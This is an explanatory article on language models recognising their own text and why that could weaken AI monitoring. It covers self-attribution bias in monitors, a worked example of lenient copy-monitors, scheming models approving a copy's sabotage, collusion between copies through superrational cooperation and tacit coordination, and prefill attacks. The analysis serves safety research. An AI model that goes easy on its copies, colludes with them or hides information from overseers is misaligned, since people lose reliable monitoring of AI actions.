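# Self-recognition in AI systems and its risks for monitoring

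## What it means for a language model to recognise itself

Self-recognition is a language model's ability to tell that a text or an action came from that model or from a copy of it. Interest in it has grown because developers now use models to check the work of other models, and the checker is often a copy of the model that did the work. Suppose a coding agent, a language model that edits software on its own, writes a patch to fix a bug. An attacker has planted a comment in the project's files, disguised as a maintainer's advice, that recommends an insecure way of running commands, and the agent follows it. A second copy of the same model must then decide whether the patch is safe to merge. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) built test cases from planted comments of this kind in *Self-Attribution Bias*.

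The reviewing copy is acting as a monitor, a model that reads another model's actions or reasoning and flags what looks harmful or wrong. (A model that scores or ranks the quality of outputs, for a benchmark or in training, is a model judge.) The safety worry is that a reviewer might pass its own work too easily, or that copies might coordinate. This raises three separate questions: whether the reviewer can tell that the patch came from its own model, whether it judges the patch more leniently than it should, and whether the recognition causes the leniency. A reviewer could approve a flawed patch without recognising it, because it has the same blind spots as the writer.

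A model can favour its own work in two ways. Self-preference is the tendency of a model acting as a judge to score its own outputs higher than equally good outputs by others. Self-attribution bias is the tendency to rate the same action as safer or more correct when the prompt presents it as the model's own.

### Tokens, turns and copies

A language model is a large neural network that predicts text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The text carries no record of who wrote it, so the network processes a sentence the same way whether it produced the sentence itself or somebody pasted it in. It can therefore recognise its own writing only by inferring from clues who wrote it.

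A language model receives a chat as one long text, with markers that divide it into user turns and assistant turns. The model writes the continuation of the assistant's turn, but developers and experimenters can also insert text there as if the model had written it. This inserted text is called a prefill.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe the assistant as a character that the network learns to simulate and that post-training refines. In pre-training, the network learns to predict books, news, code and forum threads. The resulting base model can continue a politician's speech as easily as a quarrel between strangers. In post-training, developers give it dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjust the network to make the assistant's answers more helpful and accurate.

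Post-training also seems to make a model sensitive to its own text. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a post-trained model from Meta, read its own and four other models' answers to the same 20 prompts. They measured its entropy, which is how widely it spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy was clearly lower on its own answers, and lower still when an answer appeared in the assistant's turn. The base version showed no such gap when reading the same texts, and the formatting affected its entropy only modestly. This is recognition in a thin sense, since it shows up in the model's predictions rather than in an answer to a question.

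A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. A company runs the same weights in many sessions at once, and each running session is a copy, or instance. Copies have the same habits because they have the same weights, but each has its own conversation. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts on Claude’s Constitution* (2026), a blog post on the document that Anthropic uses to shape its Claude models, points out that many instances exist only for one small subtask and have no information about the larger job. The second copy in the patch case therefore has no memory of writing the patch, only the patch itself and any information about it in the prompt.

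Whether a copy counts as "itself" is a separate question. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, list five things that a model's "I" could refer to: its weights, the running instance, the family of related models, its goal or its preferences. They told five released models about another deployment, identical but running elsewhere, and asked whether it was the model itself. Fewer than 1 percent of responses said yes. The share was 70 percent after the researchers trained the models on short dialogues stating that "I" means the weights, and zero after training on dialogues stating that "I" means this one running process. Self-recognition, as defined above, concerns only where a text came from, so a model could in principle pick out every text its copies had written and still deny that the copies are itself.

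### Three routes to recognition

The reviewer in the patch case could learn that the patch is its own from the style of the code, a statement in the prompt, or the place where the patch appears.

Style covers length, vocabulary, layout and any other habit visible in the text. When a user pastes an unlabelled patch into a fresh conversation, the model has only style to tell it whether the patch is its own. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) distinguish real recognition, which requires knowledge of one's own style, from "discriminability", which requires only noticing that two sets of texts differ. They tested a small model from Meta that wrote longer answers than most of its rivals and used length as a cue. When they trimmed all texts to the same length, the model mostly lost its ability to tell its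 own writing from that of other AI models, though it could still tell its writing from a human's. A model might also use perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to it, which tends to be low for its own output.

In stated authorship, the prompt contains a statement such as "you wrote this", so the model needs no skill at recognising its own work. It may or may not take the statement into account. Because the statement can be false, researchers can run experiments that keep the patch fixed and change only the label.

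When a patch appears in an earlier assistant turn, its position implies that the assistant wrote it, even if nobody says so. This is implied authorship. Khullar and colleagues compared three arrangements. In the first, the patch arrives in a new conversation as part of the user's message. In the second, it appears in a previous assistant turn, and the user then asks for a rating. In the third, the model writes and rates the patch in a single turn. Position changed the ratings considerably, while a bare statement of authorship changed them very little, so results for one route to self-recognition cannot be assumed to hold for another.

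The routes can also disagree, as the table shows for four common set-ups.

| What the model sees | Style points to | Statement points to | Position points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own patch, unlabelled, in a user's message | itself | nobody | someone else |
| The same, with "you wrote this" | itself | itself | someone else |
| Its own patch, in its earlier turn | itself | nobody | itself |
| Another model's patch, prefilled into its earlier turn | someone else | nobody | itself |

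Researchers call a test on-policy when a model rates text it has just generated, and off-policy when the text comes from another source. The last row is off-policy, and Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) studied that situation in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They found questions on which a model had a stable preference, such as indie games over blockbuster games, and inserted an earlier answer, presented as the model's own, that argued for blockbusters. Then they asked the model for a final choice and, separately, whether any of the assistant's text had come from outside. Models often returned to their usual preference without flagging the inserted text, or flagged it but still went along with it.

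### Names, introspection, tests and consciousness

A model's ability to name itself is different from its ability to recognise its own writing, and neither guarantees the other. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked ten models "Who are you?" Nine gave the right model family every time; the tenth, GLM, called itself Claude in half of its answers. When the same ten models had to say which of them had written a given text, they were right 10 to 11 percent of the time, about the same as guessing.

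The names models give for themselves are not very dependable either. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, gave the right family in all but six of 320 trials, while models without that step were often unsure. Under the adversarial prompts of *STEMMA* (2026), models that misreported their maker mostly claimed Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. In *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a study of how to identify the models behind automated attacks, traps that prompted agents for a model name drew 16,925 replies, of which 7,854 (46 percent) named some other model. Some of those replies seem more like stock values entered to get past a form than confusion, since the most common included placeholders and the identifiers of retired models.

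Introspection is a report by a model about its own internal state that is accurate and caused by that state. A model could recognise its own style without introspection, just as people can recognise their own handwriting without it. However, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can detect a prefill by comparing the inserted words with an internal trace of what they had been about to write, and suggests that self-recognition might sometimes work this way. The broader term metacognition, which means monitoring and regulating one's own thinking, is less useful here because *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) found no agreed definition of it for language models.

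Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to notice that it is being tested. It differs from self-recognition because it concerns the situation rather than who wrote the text. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, cites government testing in which Claude Opus 4.6, since superseded, correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time. An implausible scenario can reveal a test even to a model that has no idea who wrote any of it. The two abilities overlap in prefilled tests, where text is inserted as if the model had written it. A model that notices it didn't write a passage has a strong hint that somebody arranged the conversation.

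A model can recognise itself without being conscious. Self-awareness here means accurate information that a model has and uses about itself. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Awareness*, similarly treat it as a functional capacity that researchers can measure without settling whether the model has experiences. People often compare self-recognition in models to the mirror test, in which an experimenter puts a dot on an animal's forehead and watches whether its behaviour at the mirror changes. Li and colleagues think the test is questionable as the only criterion even for animals. A similar test would be even less reliable for software, because a program could recognise its own work perfectly by storing everything it had written and looking up each new text. Anthropic leaves open, in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), whether Claude is conscious and whether its reports about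 its inner workings are accurate.

### How researchers score the tests

In the simplest test, a model sees two texts, one of them its own, and has to pick the one it wrote. Random guessing scores about 50 percent. Many models lean towards whichever text comes first, or whichever comes second, so Ackerman and Panickssery showed each pair twice, once in each order. A model that always picks the first text then scores exactly 50 percent.

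Chance accuracy falls as the number of candidates grows, from 50 percent for two to 33 percent for three and 20 percent for five. Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) used all three sizes in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*. To compare the results, they assumed that the model gives every answer a score drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, that the average score is 0 for other models' answers and *X* for its own, and that it picks the answer with the highest score. If *X* is 0, the model is guessing. If *X* is 1, it finds its own answer 76 percent of the time among two, 63 percent among three and 49 percent among five, so these three results reflect the same ability. Even with this adjustment, a model that simply picks the better answer will beat chance whenever it is the better writer, and Davidson and colleagues concluded that their models were doing roughly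 that.

A yes/no question about a single text removes the comparison, but the baseline accuracy then depends on the mix of texts. Bai and colleagues used 1,000 texts, 100 from each of ten models, so a model that always answered "no" would be right 90 percent of the time. A model that answered "yes" to 50 of its own 100 texts and to 200 of the other 900 would be right only 75 percent of the time, even though it answered "yes" more than twice as often for its own texts as for those of other models.

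Balanced accuracy deals with this by averaging the success rates on the two kinds of text. The imaginary model gets 50 percent on its own texts and 78 percent on the rest, for a balanced accuracy of 64 percent. Always answering "no" gets 0 and 100 percent, for a balanced accuracy of 50 percent. Wang and colleagues report balanced accuracy. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 67.6 percent when they tampered with its reasoning, and since it never flagged untampered text, it caught about 35 percent of the tampering. The ten models tested by Bai and colleagues averaged 82 percent on the shorter texts, but that figure is raw accuracy and is below the baseline.

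A model may also have the information it needs to recognise its own text but be reluctant to claim it. In one reasoning trace printed by Bai and colleagues, GPT-5 leaned towards "no" on the ground that claiming authorship without certainty is a bad idea. Researchers can get around this reluctance if they can see the model's probabilities. Ackerman and Panickssery checked whether the probability of "Yes" was higher after the model's own text than after the other author's, even if "No" was the more likely answer both times. Guessing would score 50 percent on this test, and their model scored 61 percent against human summaries of BBC news articles.

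AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", extends that idea to every possible pairing. It is the probability that a randomly chosen text of one kind gets a higher score than a randomly chosen text of the other kind, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect sorting. If a model gives its own three texts scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three texts it didn't write 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, its own text scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.78. Halving all six scores would not change the AUROC. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) computes the same quantity by moving a cut-off through the whole range of scores and recording the hits and false alarms at each point.

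AUROC measures how well scores separate two kinds of item, which need not be "mine" and "not mine". Khullar and colleagues used it to measure how well a model's ratings separated patches that passed the project's tests from patches that failed. The AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated its patches in a fresh conversation and 0.89 when it rated them in the same turn in which it wrote them. This means a failing patch outranked a passing one in about 1 pair out of 100 in the fresh conversation and about 11 out of 100 in the same turn. The model judged its patches less accurately in the same turn, but self-recognition is only one possible explanation.

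## Why self-recognition could weaken monitoring and help copies coordinate

A reviewer that misjudges its own patches is a nuisance in one project. It becomes a safety problem if the same weakness runs through much of the checking that people rely on. The argument that self-recognition could cause this has five premises:

- A few models do much of the work.
- The same model often acts and checks.
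- The checker can tell its own work from other work.
- It judges its own work more leniently.
- Nobody notices.

The conclusion needs all five, and some are much easier to defend than others.

### The monitoring argument

Davidson and colleagues argue that most applications will depend on a few commercial providers because frontier models are so expensive to build. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) add in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that users have reason to choose one of the few most capable models, and that interacting agents already often run on the same model family. A company that buys everything from one provider faces the same concentration even if the wider market is varied.

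A company could, however, have one developer's model write its code and another developer's model review it, though the reviewer may then be less capable. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, discuss monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. They hold that such a monitor's success depends on its capability, its freedom from collusion with the model it watches, and its resistance to biased reasoning, which can mislead it even when nobody intends that. Collusion here means that two systems favour each other against the interest of the people who rely on one to check the other. The most capable monitor a company can buy may well be a copy of the model that did the work, so the company may have to give up some capability to get independence.

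The argument depends on a model recognizing its own output while working as a monitor. Experimenters ask a model directly whether it wrote a text, whereas a monitor is asked about safety, so authorship has to affect its answer without being mentioned. A ten-line patch also leaves less room for style than an essay does, and the monitor may see its own model's work mixed with work by people and other models.

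A monitor is lenient only if believing that a copy acted also makes it less suspicious of an action it would otherwise flag. The belief could instead make it more suspicious, since a model that knows its own usual mistakes might check for them more carefully. Leniency could come from a simple bias or be a deliberate favour. A scheming model, which pursues hidden goals while appearing to cooperate, might knowingly approve a copy's sabotage. Khullar and colleagues think the bias they measured probably isn't caused by scheming, though its consequences are similar.

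Developers can do most about the last premise. They can mix known bad actions into the monitor's cases and count how many it flags, provided those actions come from the same model the monitor will face in use. Davies and Bearman want developers to publish the share of harmful behaviours that get past their monitoring, along with any material differences between the tested set-up and the one in production. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish some detection results, but they share no standard benchmark. People can also read a monitor's reasoning for signs of favouritism. That check may be getting weaker, because OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

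### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how recognition and leniency combine. Suppose a monitor normally catches 90 percent of bad actions, but only 40 percent of those it attributes to a copy of itself. It correctly attributes 70 percent of its own model's texts to that model, but also misattributes 20 percent of all other texts to it.

If everything the monitor checks comes from its own model, then out of 100 bad actions it recognizes 70 as a copy's work and catches 28 of those. It catches 27 of the other 30, for a total of 55. If the prompt tells the monitor that the author is a copy, it catches only 40, even if it has no ability to recognize a copy's work itself.

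Mistaken recognition also weakens monitoring. When the monitor checks only other authors' work, it mistakes 20 of every 100 bad actions for its own and catches 80 of the 100 overall. A developer who tested it on another model's actions would therefore measure a detection rate of 80 percent and would not learn that the rate for the monitor's own copies was 55 percent.

If only 100 of 1,000 texts (10 percent) are the model's own, it labels 70 of those 100 and 180 of the other 900 as its own. Only 70 of those 250 labels, or 28 percent, are correct.

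| What the monitor checks | How often it takes the author for a copy | Bad actions it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Only other authors' work | 20% | 80% |
| One tenth its own, the rest by others | 25% | 77.5% |
| Only its own work, unlabelled | 70% | 55% |
| Only its own work, with a true label | 100% | 40% |

The mixed row assumes that bad actions are equally common in both kinds of work. In every row, the drop from 90 percent equals the middle column multiplied by 50 points, the gap between the strict and lenient rates. In the mixed row, 72 percent of the drop comes from other authors' actions that the monitor mistook for its own, so an auditor who looked only for favouritism towards real copies would miss most of it.

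How lenient the monitor is toward copies matters as much as whether it recognises them. If its catch rate fell by 5 points instead of 50 when it judged the author to be a copy, the monitor that checked only its own unlabelled work would still catch 86.5 percent of bad actions. The choice between a more capable monitor and a more independent one depends on whose work it checks. A weaker monitor from another developer that caught 60 percent of bad actions regardless of author would catch more than the copy when all the work came from one model (60 against 55 percent), but far fewer on the mixed work (60 against 77.5 percent).

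### One model on both sides of a dispute

A monitor and the model it watches are supposed to serve the same people. Davidson and colleagues worry about copies of one model serving parties with opposed interests. In their example, two copies of the same lawyer represent opposite sides in a lawsuit. The copies are identical except that each has only its own client's confidential information. Professional rules stop a human lawyer from representing both sides or passing on a client's secrets. Davidson and colleagues call the dangers that follow from the copies' recognising each other "mirror risks".

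Some of these risks arise even when each copy works hard for its own side. A copy that recognises its opponent as another copy can predict the opponent's next moves by working out what it would do itself, or infer what the other client has told the opponent. Suppose two copies are acting as lawyers for opposing clients, and one opens by offering to settle for $80,000. If the other copy would open at that figure only for a client who would accept $60,000, it has learned that the opposing client would probably accept $60,000, which that client wanted to keep private.

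Once the copies recognise that they are the same model, they might also go easier on each other without telling the clients. Ackerman and Panickssery describe a related possibility, in which a model withholds certain information from people and shares it only when it knows it is talking to itself. Anthropic also names collusion between copies as a risk.

Parts of this arrangement already exist. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) lists commercial agents that deal with outsiders for a customer: Pine AI argues over bills and cancels subscriptions by phone, and voice agents in the Qwen app and in Honor's YOYO assistant book restaurants. The other party to such a call may have interests that conflict with the customer's, and if that party also uses an agent, both agents may run on the same model. Anthropic set up this situation deliberately in *Project Deal*, a market experiment in which AI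 agents represent both parties to a sale. One agent called it "cosmically correct" that the goods were going to "a fellow Claude". The remark shows an agent bringing up a shared identity during a negotiation, though it isn't evidence that the agent gave a discount.

### Superrationality

Copies might be able to act together without exchanging any messages. Hofstadter (1985) set out the reasoning for this in *Metamagical Themas*, a collection of *Scientific American* columns. He applied it to people playing a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who cannot contact each other each choose "cooperate" or "defect" once.

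| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | You get $3, the other gets $3 | You get $0, the other gets $5 |
| You defect | You get $5, the other gets $0 | You get $1, the other gets $1 |

The standard advice is to defect. If the other player cooperates, defecting earns you $5 instead of $3, and if the other player defects, it earns you $1 instead of nothing. Both players know this, so both defect and get $1, although they could have had $3 each by cooperating.

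Hofstadter thought that this analysis left something out. If reason alone settles the question, two good reasoners will reach the same answer, just as two schoolchildren in different states who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39. The only possible outcomes are then $3 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect, and a player who sees this will cooperate. Hofstadter called players superrational if they are rational, count on the other players to be rational, and count on the others to do the same in turn. Tossing a coin does not improve on cooperating, because if both players cooperate with probability *p*, each can expect 1 + 3*p* − *p*² dollars, which rises until *p* reaches 1.

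Your choice can be evidence of what the other player will choose, even though it has no effect on their choice. Sidney Nagel, one of the friends on whom Hofstadter tried the game, defected because he couldn't affect everyone else's answers and might as well treat them as already fixed. Hofstadter agreed that the players don't influence each other. But a child who corrects 49 to 39 now has a better idea of what is on the other children's papers, even though she hasn't changed what they wrote.

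Philosophers still disagree about which choice is right. Under causal decision theory, you count only what your action brings about, so you defect. Under evidential decision theory, you can treat your own choice as evidence about the other player's, which can favour cooperation. Kundu and colleagues call the evidential reasoning controversial, but they think it fits AI agents much better than it fits people, because two agents may use the same module to decide.

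It did not fit Hofstadter's friends. Twenty of them each made a single choice, to cooperate or defect, which applied against all nineteen others. Each would have earned $57 if everyone had cooperated and $19 if everyone had defected. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while six cooperated and earned $15 each. Some of the six had reasons of their own. One, for example, did not want an international journal to record him as a defector.

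Copies of a model are more likely to think alike than a group of clever friends, but they don't match perfectly, because software samples their tokens at random and their prompts differ. How often they must match for cooperation to earn more than defection depends on what a copy does when it doesn't match. Let *q* be the probability that the other player makes the same choice as you. If a player who doesn't match you does the opposite, cooperating earns 3*q* dollars on average and defecting earns *q* + 5(1 − *q*), so cooperating earns more when *q* is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. If a player who doesn't match you defects whatever you do, defecting always earns you $1, and cooperating earns more on average when *q* is above 1/3.

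Language models reason along these lines, at least when they are told how similar the other player is. Kundu and colleagues gave nine models a similarity score between 0 and 100 percent and had them play a one-shot dilemma ten times at each score. When the prompt left out similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When it included a score, six of the nine always defected at 0 percent and always cooperated at 100 percent, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70 percent when the score was 80 percent, then fell back to zero as the score rose further.

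The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated mostly to maximise their own payoff, with concern for the two players' joint welfare largely absent. Models might therefore collude even without any fondness for their own kind. This risk may also grow with capability, since Kundu and colleagues cite an Anthropic evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7 in which more capable models were more favourable to evidential decision theory. However, similarity increased cooperation much less in games with more than two players, so collusion between one actor and one monitor seems more plausible than collusion among thousands of models.

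Whether any of this harms anyone depends on the game. If two parties are fighting over a fixed sum, one can gain only what the other loses, so superrational lawyers would have no reason to cooperate. But if copies of one model set prices for two rival shops, each shop earns more when both keep prices high, and their customers pay more. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) cites Daniel Glad of the US Department of Justice, who said that no company can call its AI governance mature if nobody there asks whether its tools help it coordinate with competitors. An actor and its monitor would be in a prisoner's dilemma only if both stood to gain from the monitor's silence, which depends on what their training and instructions have made them pursue.

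### When recognition is unnecessary, and when it is not enough

Both arguments rely on recognition more than they need to. A monitor doesn't need to recognize a copy if it can safely assume it is checking one, for instance because the prompt names the model or the company is known to use only one model. In the worked example, this assumption did more damage than the monitor's actual ability to recognize copies.

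A model may cooperate with an agent it believes is similar to itself even if that belief is wrong. Kundu and colleagues told models that their similarity score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, which reveal nothing about how an agent makes decisions. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly discounted these scores, but Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated more as the scores rose. In another test, models read a different model's answers and explanations on a very hard exam and estimated how similar the two were. The estimates were high, but the models' answers agreed much less often. A model that wrongly believes a different model is a near-copy could cooperate with it in the same way. Za, Panos and Cuheln, whom Kundu and colleagues cite, found that cooperation depended on whether a model expected the other player to reason the same way, not on whether the two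 were the same model. So although most models in Hao and Ho's work refused to call another deployment "itself", that refusal does not protect against this kind of coordination.

Copies can also coordinate without thinking about each other, because they have similar habits. Ballestero and colleagues asked 16 language models and a group of people to name simple things, such as a letter of the alphabet or a city. When the task rewarded giving the same answer as a partner, copies of the same model matched 72 percent of the time without communicating, compared with 31 percent for pairs of people. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy changed what it wrote about the partner in its reasoning but had little effect on the results.

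Those habits persisted even when the task rewarded giving different answers. Copies still matched 27 percent of the time, against 4 percent for people. Naming cities is very different from reviewing code, but the result gives reason to doubt that a company can get an independent second opinion from a copy just by asking it to think differently. Ballestero and colleagues also work through a hiring example in which two firms' AI agents screen the same applicants. Nobody colludes, and neither agent recognises the other. If the agents study different documents, 73 percent of each firm's recruits are highly productive. The share falls to 69 percent if both agents study the same documents, because they make the same mistakes.

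A monitor can also miss bad actions because it shares blind spots with the model it watches. Such a monitor might show no leniency and still catch only 55 percent of that model's bad actions, the same rate as the biased monitor in the worked example. A test that varies only the stated author can distinguish the two. A biased monitor will do better when the action is attributed to another model, while a monitor with blind spots will do equally badly either way. The difference matters because hiding the author's identity can help only against bias, while blind spots require a different kind of checker.

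Recognition alone is also not enough to weaken monitoring or make copies coordinate. In the worked example, a monitor that recognised all its own texts but treated all authors alike would still catch 90 percent. In the dilemma, GPT 5.4 mini kept defecting even when told that its similarity to the other player was 100 percent, because it tended to treat that player as a separate decision-maker it could not control. Knowing that they are copies does not give the two lawyers in the lawsuit a reason to favour each other over their clients' interests.

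Tacit cooperation also requires each side to believe that the other reasons as it does. If two copies each independently recognise the other 70 percent of the time, both succeed in only 49 percent of their encounters. In the rest, at least one lacks this reason to cooperate. Operators remove this obstacle if they tell both agents in the prompt that they are copies of the same model, so what operators disclose may matter more than how well the agents recognise style.

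### What self-recognition could be good for

Bai and colleagues argue that accountability requires self-recognition, because a model must recognise an output as its own before it can admit its mistakes, and that people will not trust AI systems that cannot do this. The argument draws on human relationships and applies only partly to AI. A company can check its records to find out which model approved a faulty patch. Those records are more reliable than the model's opinion, and the company, rather than the model, has to answer for the damage. Recognition would be more useful where no records exist, for example when a user pastes in an old answer and asks the model to correct it.

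Bai and colleagues also point out that researchers who give models personality questionnaires tend to assume self-recognition. If a model has no stable picture of itself, its answers about its own character are less informative.

The security benefit is more concrete. An attacker may use a prefill to make it look as if the model has already agreed to something harmful. A model that could tell the words were not its own would have reason to disregard them, and Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that researchers could use this ability to make models resistant to malicious prompts. The model would also have to act on what it noticed, which the models Wang and colleagues tested often failed to do. The same skill would make the model harder to test with prefills.

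Watermarks involve a similar trade-off. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's output that lets auditors trace text to the system that produced it. Davidson and colleagues warn that watermarks could also expose models to unwanted detection, and they cite a method for "stealing" watermarks as a reason to doubt that the pattern would stay secret. If copies of a model could read the watermark, they could use it to recognize each other's text far more reliably than by style.

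Users sometimes want copies to cooperate. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests that large numbers of agents can coordinate with very little communication by expecting similar agents to behave similarly. In the dilemmas that Kundu and colleagues ran, models mostly cooperated when given scores based on how similarly the two had answered moral or personality questions, and they recovered about 72 percent of the best possible joint payoff. This tendency to cooperate would be welcome in two delivery agents sharing a loading bay, but not in two agents bidding against each other at an auction. Kundu and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone who gives agents such scores also add safeguards against collusion.

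## Tests of whether models can identify their own writing

In the worked example, which used invented figures, the monitor recognised 70 percent of its own model's unlabelled texts and misidentified 20 percent of other texts as its own model's. Researchers have measured this ability in real models since 2023, and their results seem to conflict. Some models identify their own text about 80 percent of the time, while others do no better than guessing. Much of the conflict comes from differences between the tests. Tests may show a model one text or two, ask it to distinguish its own writing from a human's or another model's, and use a question that does or doesn't allow a cautious default answer.

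An early study, *AI Content Self-Detection for Transformer-based Large Language Models* (Caiado and Hahsler, 2023), found large differences between models. Google's Bard detected its own text with 94 percent accuracy and OpenAI's ChatGPT with 83 percent, while Anthropic's Claude seemed unable to detect its own.

### Security questions

A bank asks for the name of your first pet because few other people know the answer. Davidson and colleagues wondered in 2024 whether a language model could devise a question that would work the same way for itself. Their test had three steps:

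1. Each of ten models wrote 500 questions. The instruction was to design a prompt whose answer would reveal whether it came from another instance of the same model or from a different one.
2. All ten models answered a sample of these questions. Nobody told them what the questions were for, and a model had no memory of having written any of them.
3. Each model saw a question with two, three or five answers, one of them its own, and had to pick its own.

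The researchers excluded answers that named a model or a company, which left 50 to 200 usable questions from each author. Every model gave more than 45,000 verdicts. The panel, now outdated, consisted of three sizes of Claude 3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Mixtral 8x22B and Command R+.

Many of the questions called for arbitrary choices, such as inventing an entity and giving it three powers. Any answer was acceptable, so a model that knew its own habits might recognize what it had invented. Other questions, such as a request to count the letter "e" in a sentence, were useless for this test because every competent model should give the same answer. Models did no better on their own questions than on other models' questions. No more than five of the ten models scored above 70 percent on any single question.

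Several models beat chance overall, but others scored well below it, which guessing would not produce. The head-to-head results suggest a reason, since Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5 both usually chose the answer by Opus. Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88 percent of the time, while GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only about 30 percent of the time. The order of preference was similar across the panel and resembled a public ranking of model ability, with GPT-4 as the clear exception. The order stayed similar when the researchers asked the models which answer they preferred, without mentioning authorship.

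Davidson and colleagues suspect that post-training is responsible. Developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly, so it may treat any highly rated answer as something it would write. If different companies' raters like similar answers, their models would pick the same answer as their own.

Some models exceeded 90 percent accuracy on particular questions, usually because of a verbal habit. Llama 3 70B tended to compliment the user, and Claude 3 Opus often began with a soft refusal and then answered anyway. With answers capped at 100 words, Opus identified its own answer 62 percent of the time when the answer had no such habits and 82 percent when it opened with a preamble. Llama 3 70B's accuracy rose from 67 percent to 88 percent when its answer contained a refusal. Both models beat chance even without these habits, though a preference for the better answer could explain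 that.

The order of the answers also affected which one the models chose. Opus favoured the last answer, and Llama 3 8B strongly favoured the first. Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no preference between two answers but favoured the last ones when there were three or five. Longer answers strengthened each bias. Davidson and colleagues shuffled the order, which stops position bias from inflating the score but can't reveal any self-recognition that the bias hides.

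### Telling oneself from a person

Laine, Chughtai and colleagues (2024) included a self-recognition task in their Situational Awareness Dataset, a set of tests of what models know about themselves and their circumstances. The model reads two texts, one its own and one by a human, and tries to pick out its own. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes the results as mixed, with some models clearly above chance. In *AwarenessBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) reused the task as one of 15 tests for 18 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 50 out of 100 on every test. People scored 100 percent on the self-recognition task in a pilot.

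A model can tell its own text from a human's by noticing which one an AI wrote, so success at this task is weak evidence of self-recognition. This limits what can be concluded from two studies. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that GPT-4 could distinguish its text from a human's, and Ackerman and Panickssery found a similar ability in the chat version of Llama 3 8B but not in the base version.

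Models have since become very good at spotting AI text in general. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave 72 models the same documents and asked whether a human or an AI had written the prose. GPT-4o, from 2024, averaged 55 percent, and Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, averaged 94 percent. In a larger set, Gemini 4 Carbon mistook one of 9,687 human documents for AI text. A model this good could probably score very highly on the task from the Situational Awareness Dataset without knowing anything about its own style, so a useful test now needs to compare the model's writing with that of other AI systems.

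### Claiming or denying a single text

In October 2025, Bai and colleagues tested whether ten models could identify their own writing: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3, GLM 4.5, Qwen3 235B and Grok 4. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, on subjects such as remote work and biodiversity. Every model then read all 1,000 texts of each length, one at a time, and answered yes or no when asked whether it had generated the text.

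When asked whether they had written a text, the ten models averaged 82.1 percent accuracy on the short texts and 72.3 percent on the long ones. The best only matched the 90 percent that a model would have scored by always answering "no". DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-5 and Grok almost never claimed a text, while GLM claimed nearly half of them. The lowest score on the long texts, 11.4 percent, must belong to Gemini, the only model that mostly answered "yes" there; always answering "yes" would have scored 10 percent. The models did worse on the long texts on average, even though longer texts hold more clues to style. Bai and colleagues think the extra material mostly strengthened whatever bias a model already had.

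The 90 percent baseline, set by always answering "no", is hard to beat. A model does better only if its correct claims of authorship outnumber its false ones, even though other authors' texts outnumber its own nine to one. The F1 score is more informative here. It combines the share of a model's claims that are correct with the share of its own texts that it claims. Always answering "yes" gives an F1 score of 18 percent, and none of the ten models tested reached 30 percent. These scores rule out strong recognition but not weak recognition, because a model that claimed 50 of its own texts and 200 of the others would score 29 percent.

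Bai and colleagues also asked the models to choose the author from a list of all ten, where random guessing would be right 10 percent of the time. The models did less than one percentage point better than that. The paper's introduction reports 10.3 percent accuracy for the short texts and 10.9 percent for the long ones. The results section swaps these figures, but the significance tests in the appendix match the introduction.

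In 97.7 percent of their guesses on the long texts, the tested models named one of the four GPT and Claude models, which had written 40 percent of the texts. On the short texts, the figure was 94 percent. This preference does not by itself explain the poor score, because random guessing among those four models would also be right 10 percent of the time. The tested models also failed to tell the four apart. GPT-4.1 named itself as the author of every text, so it was right only about its own.

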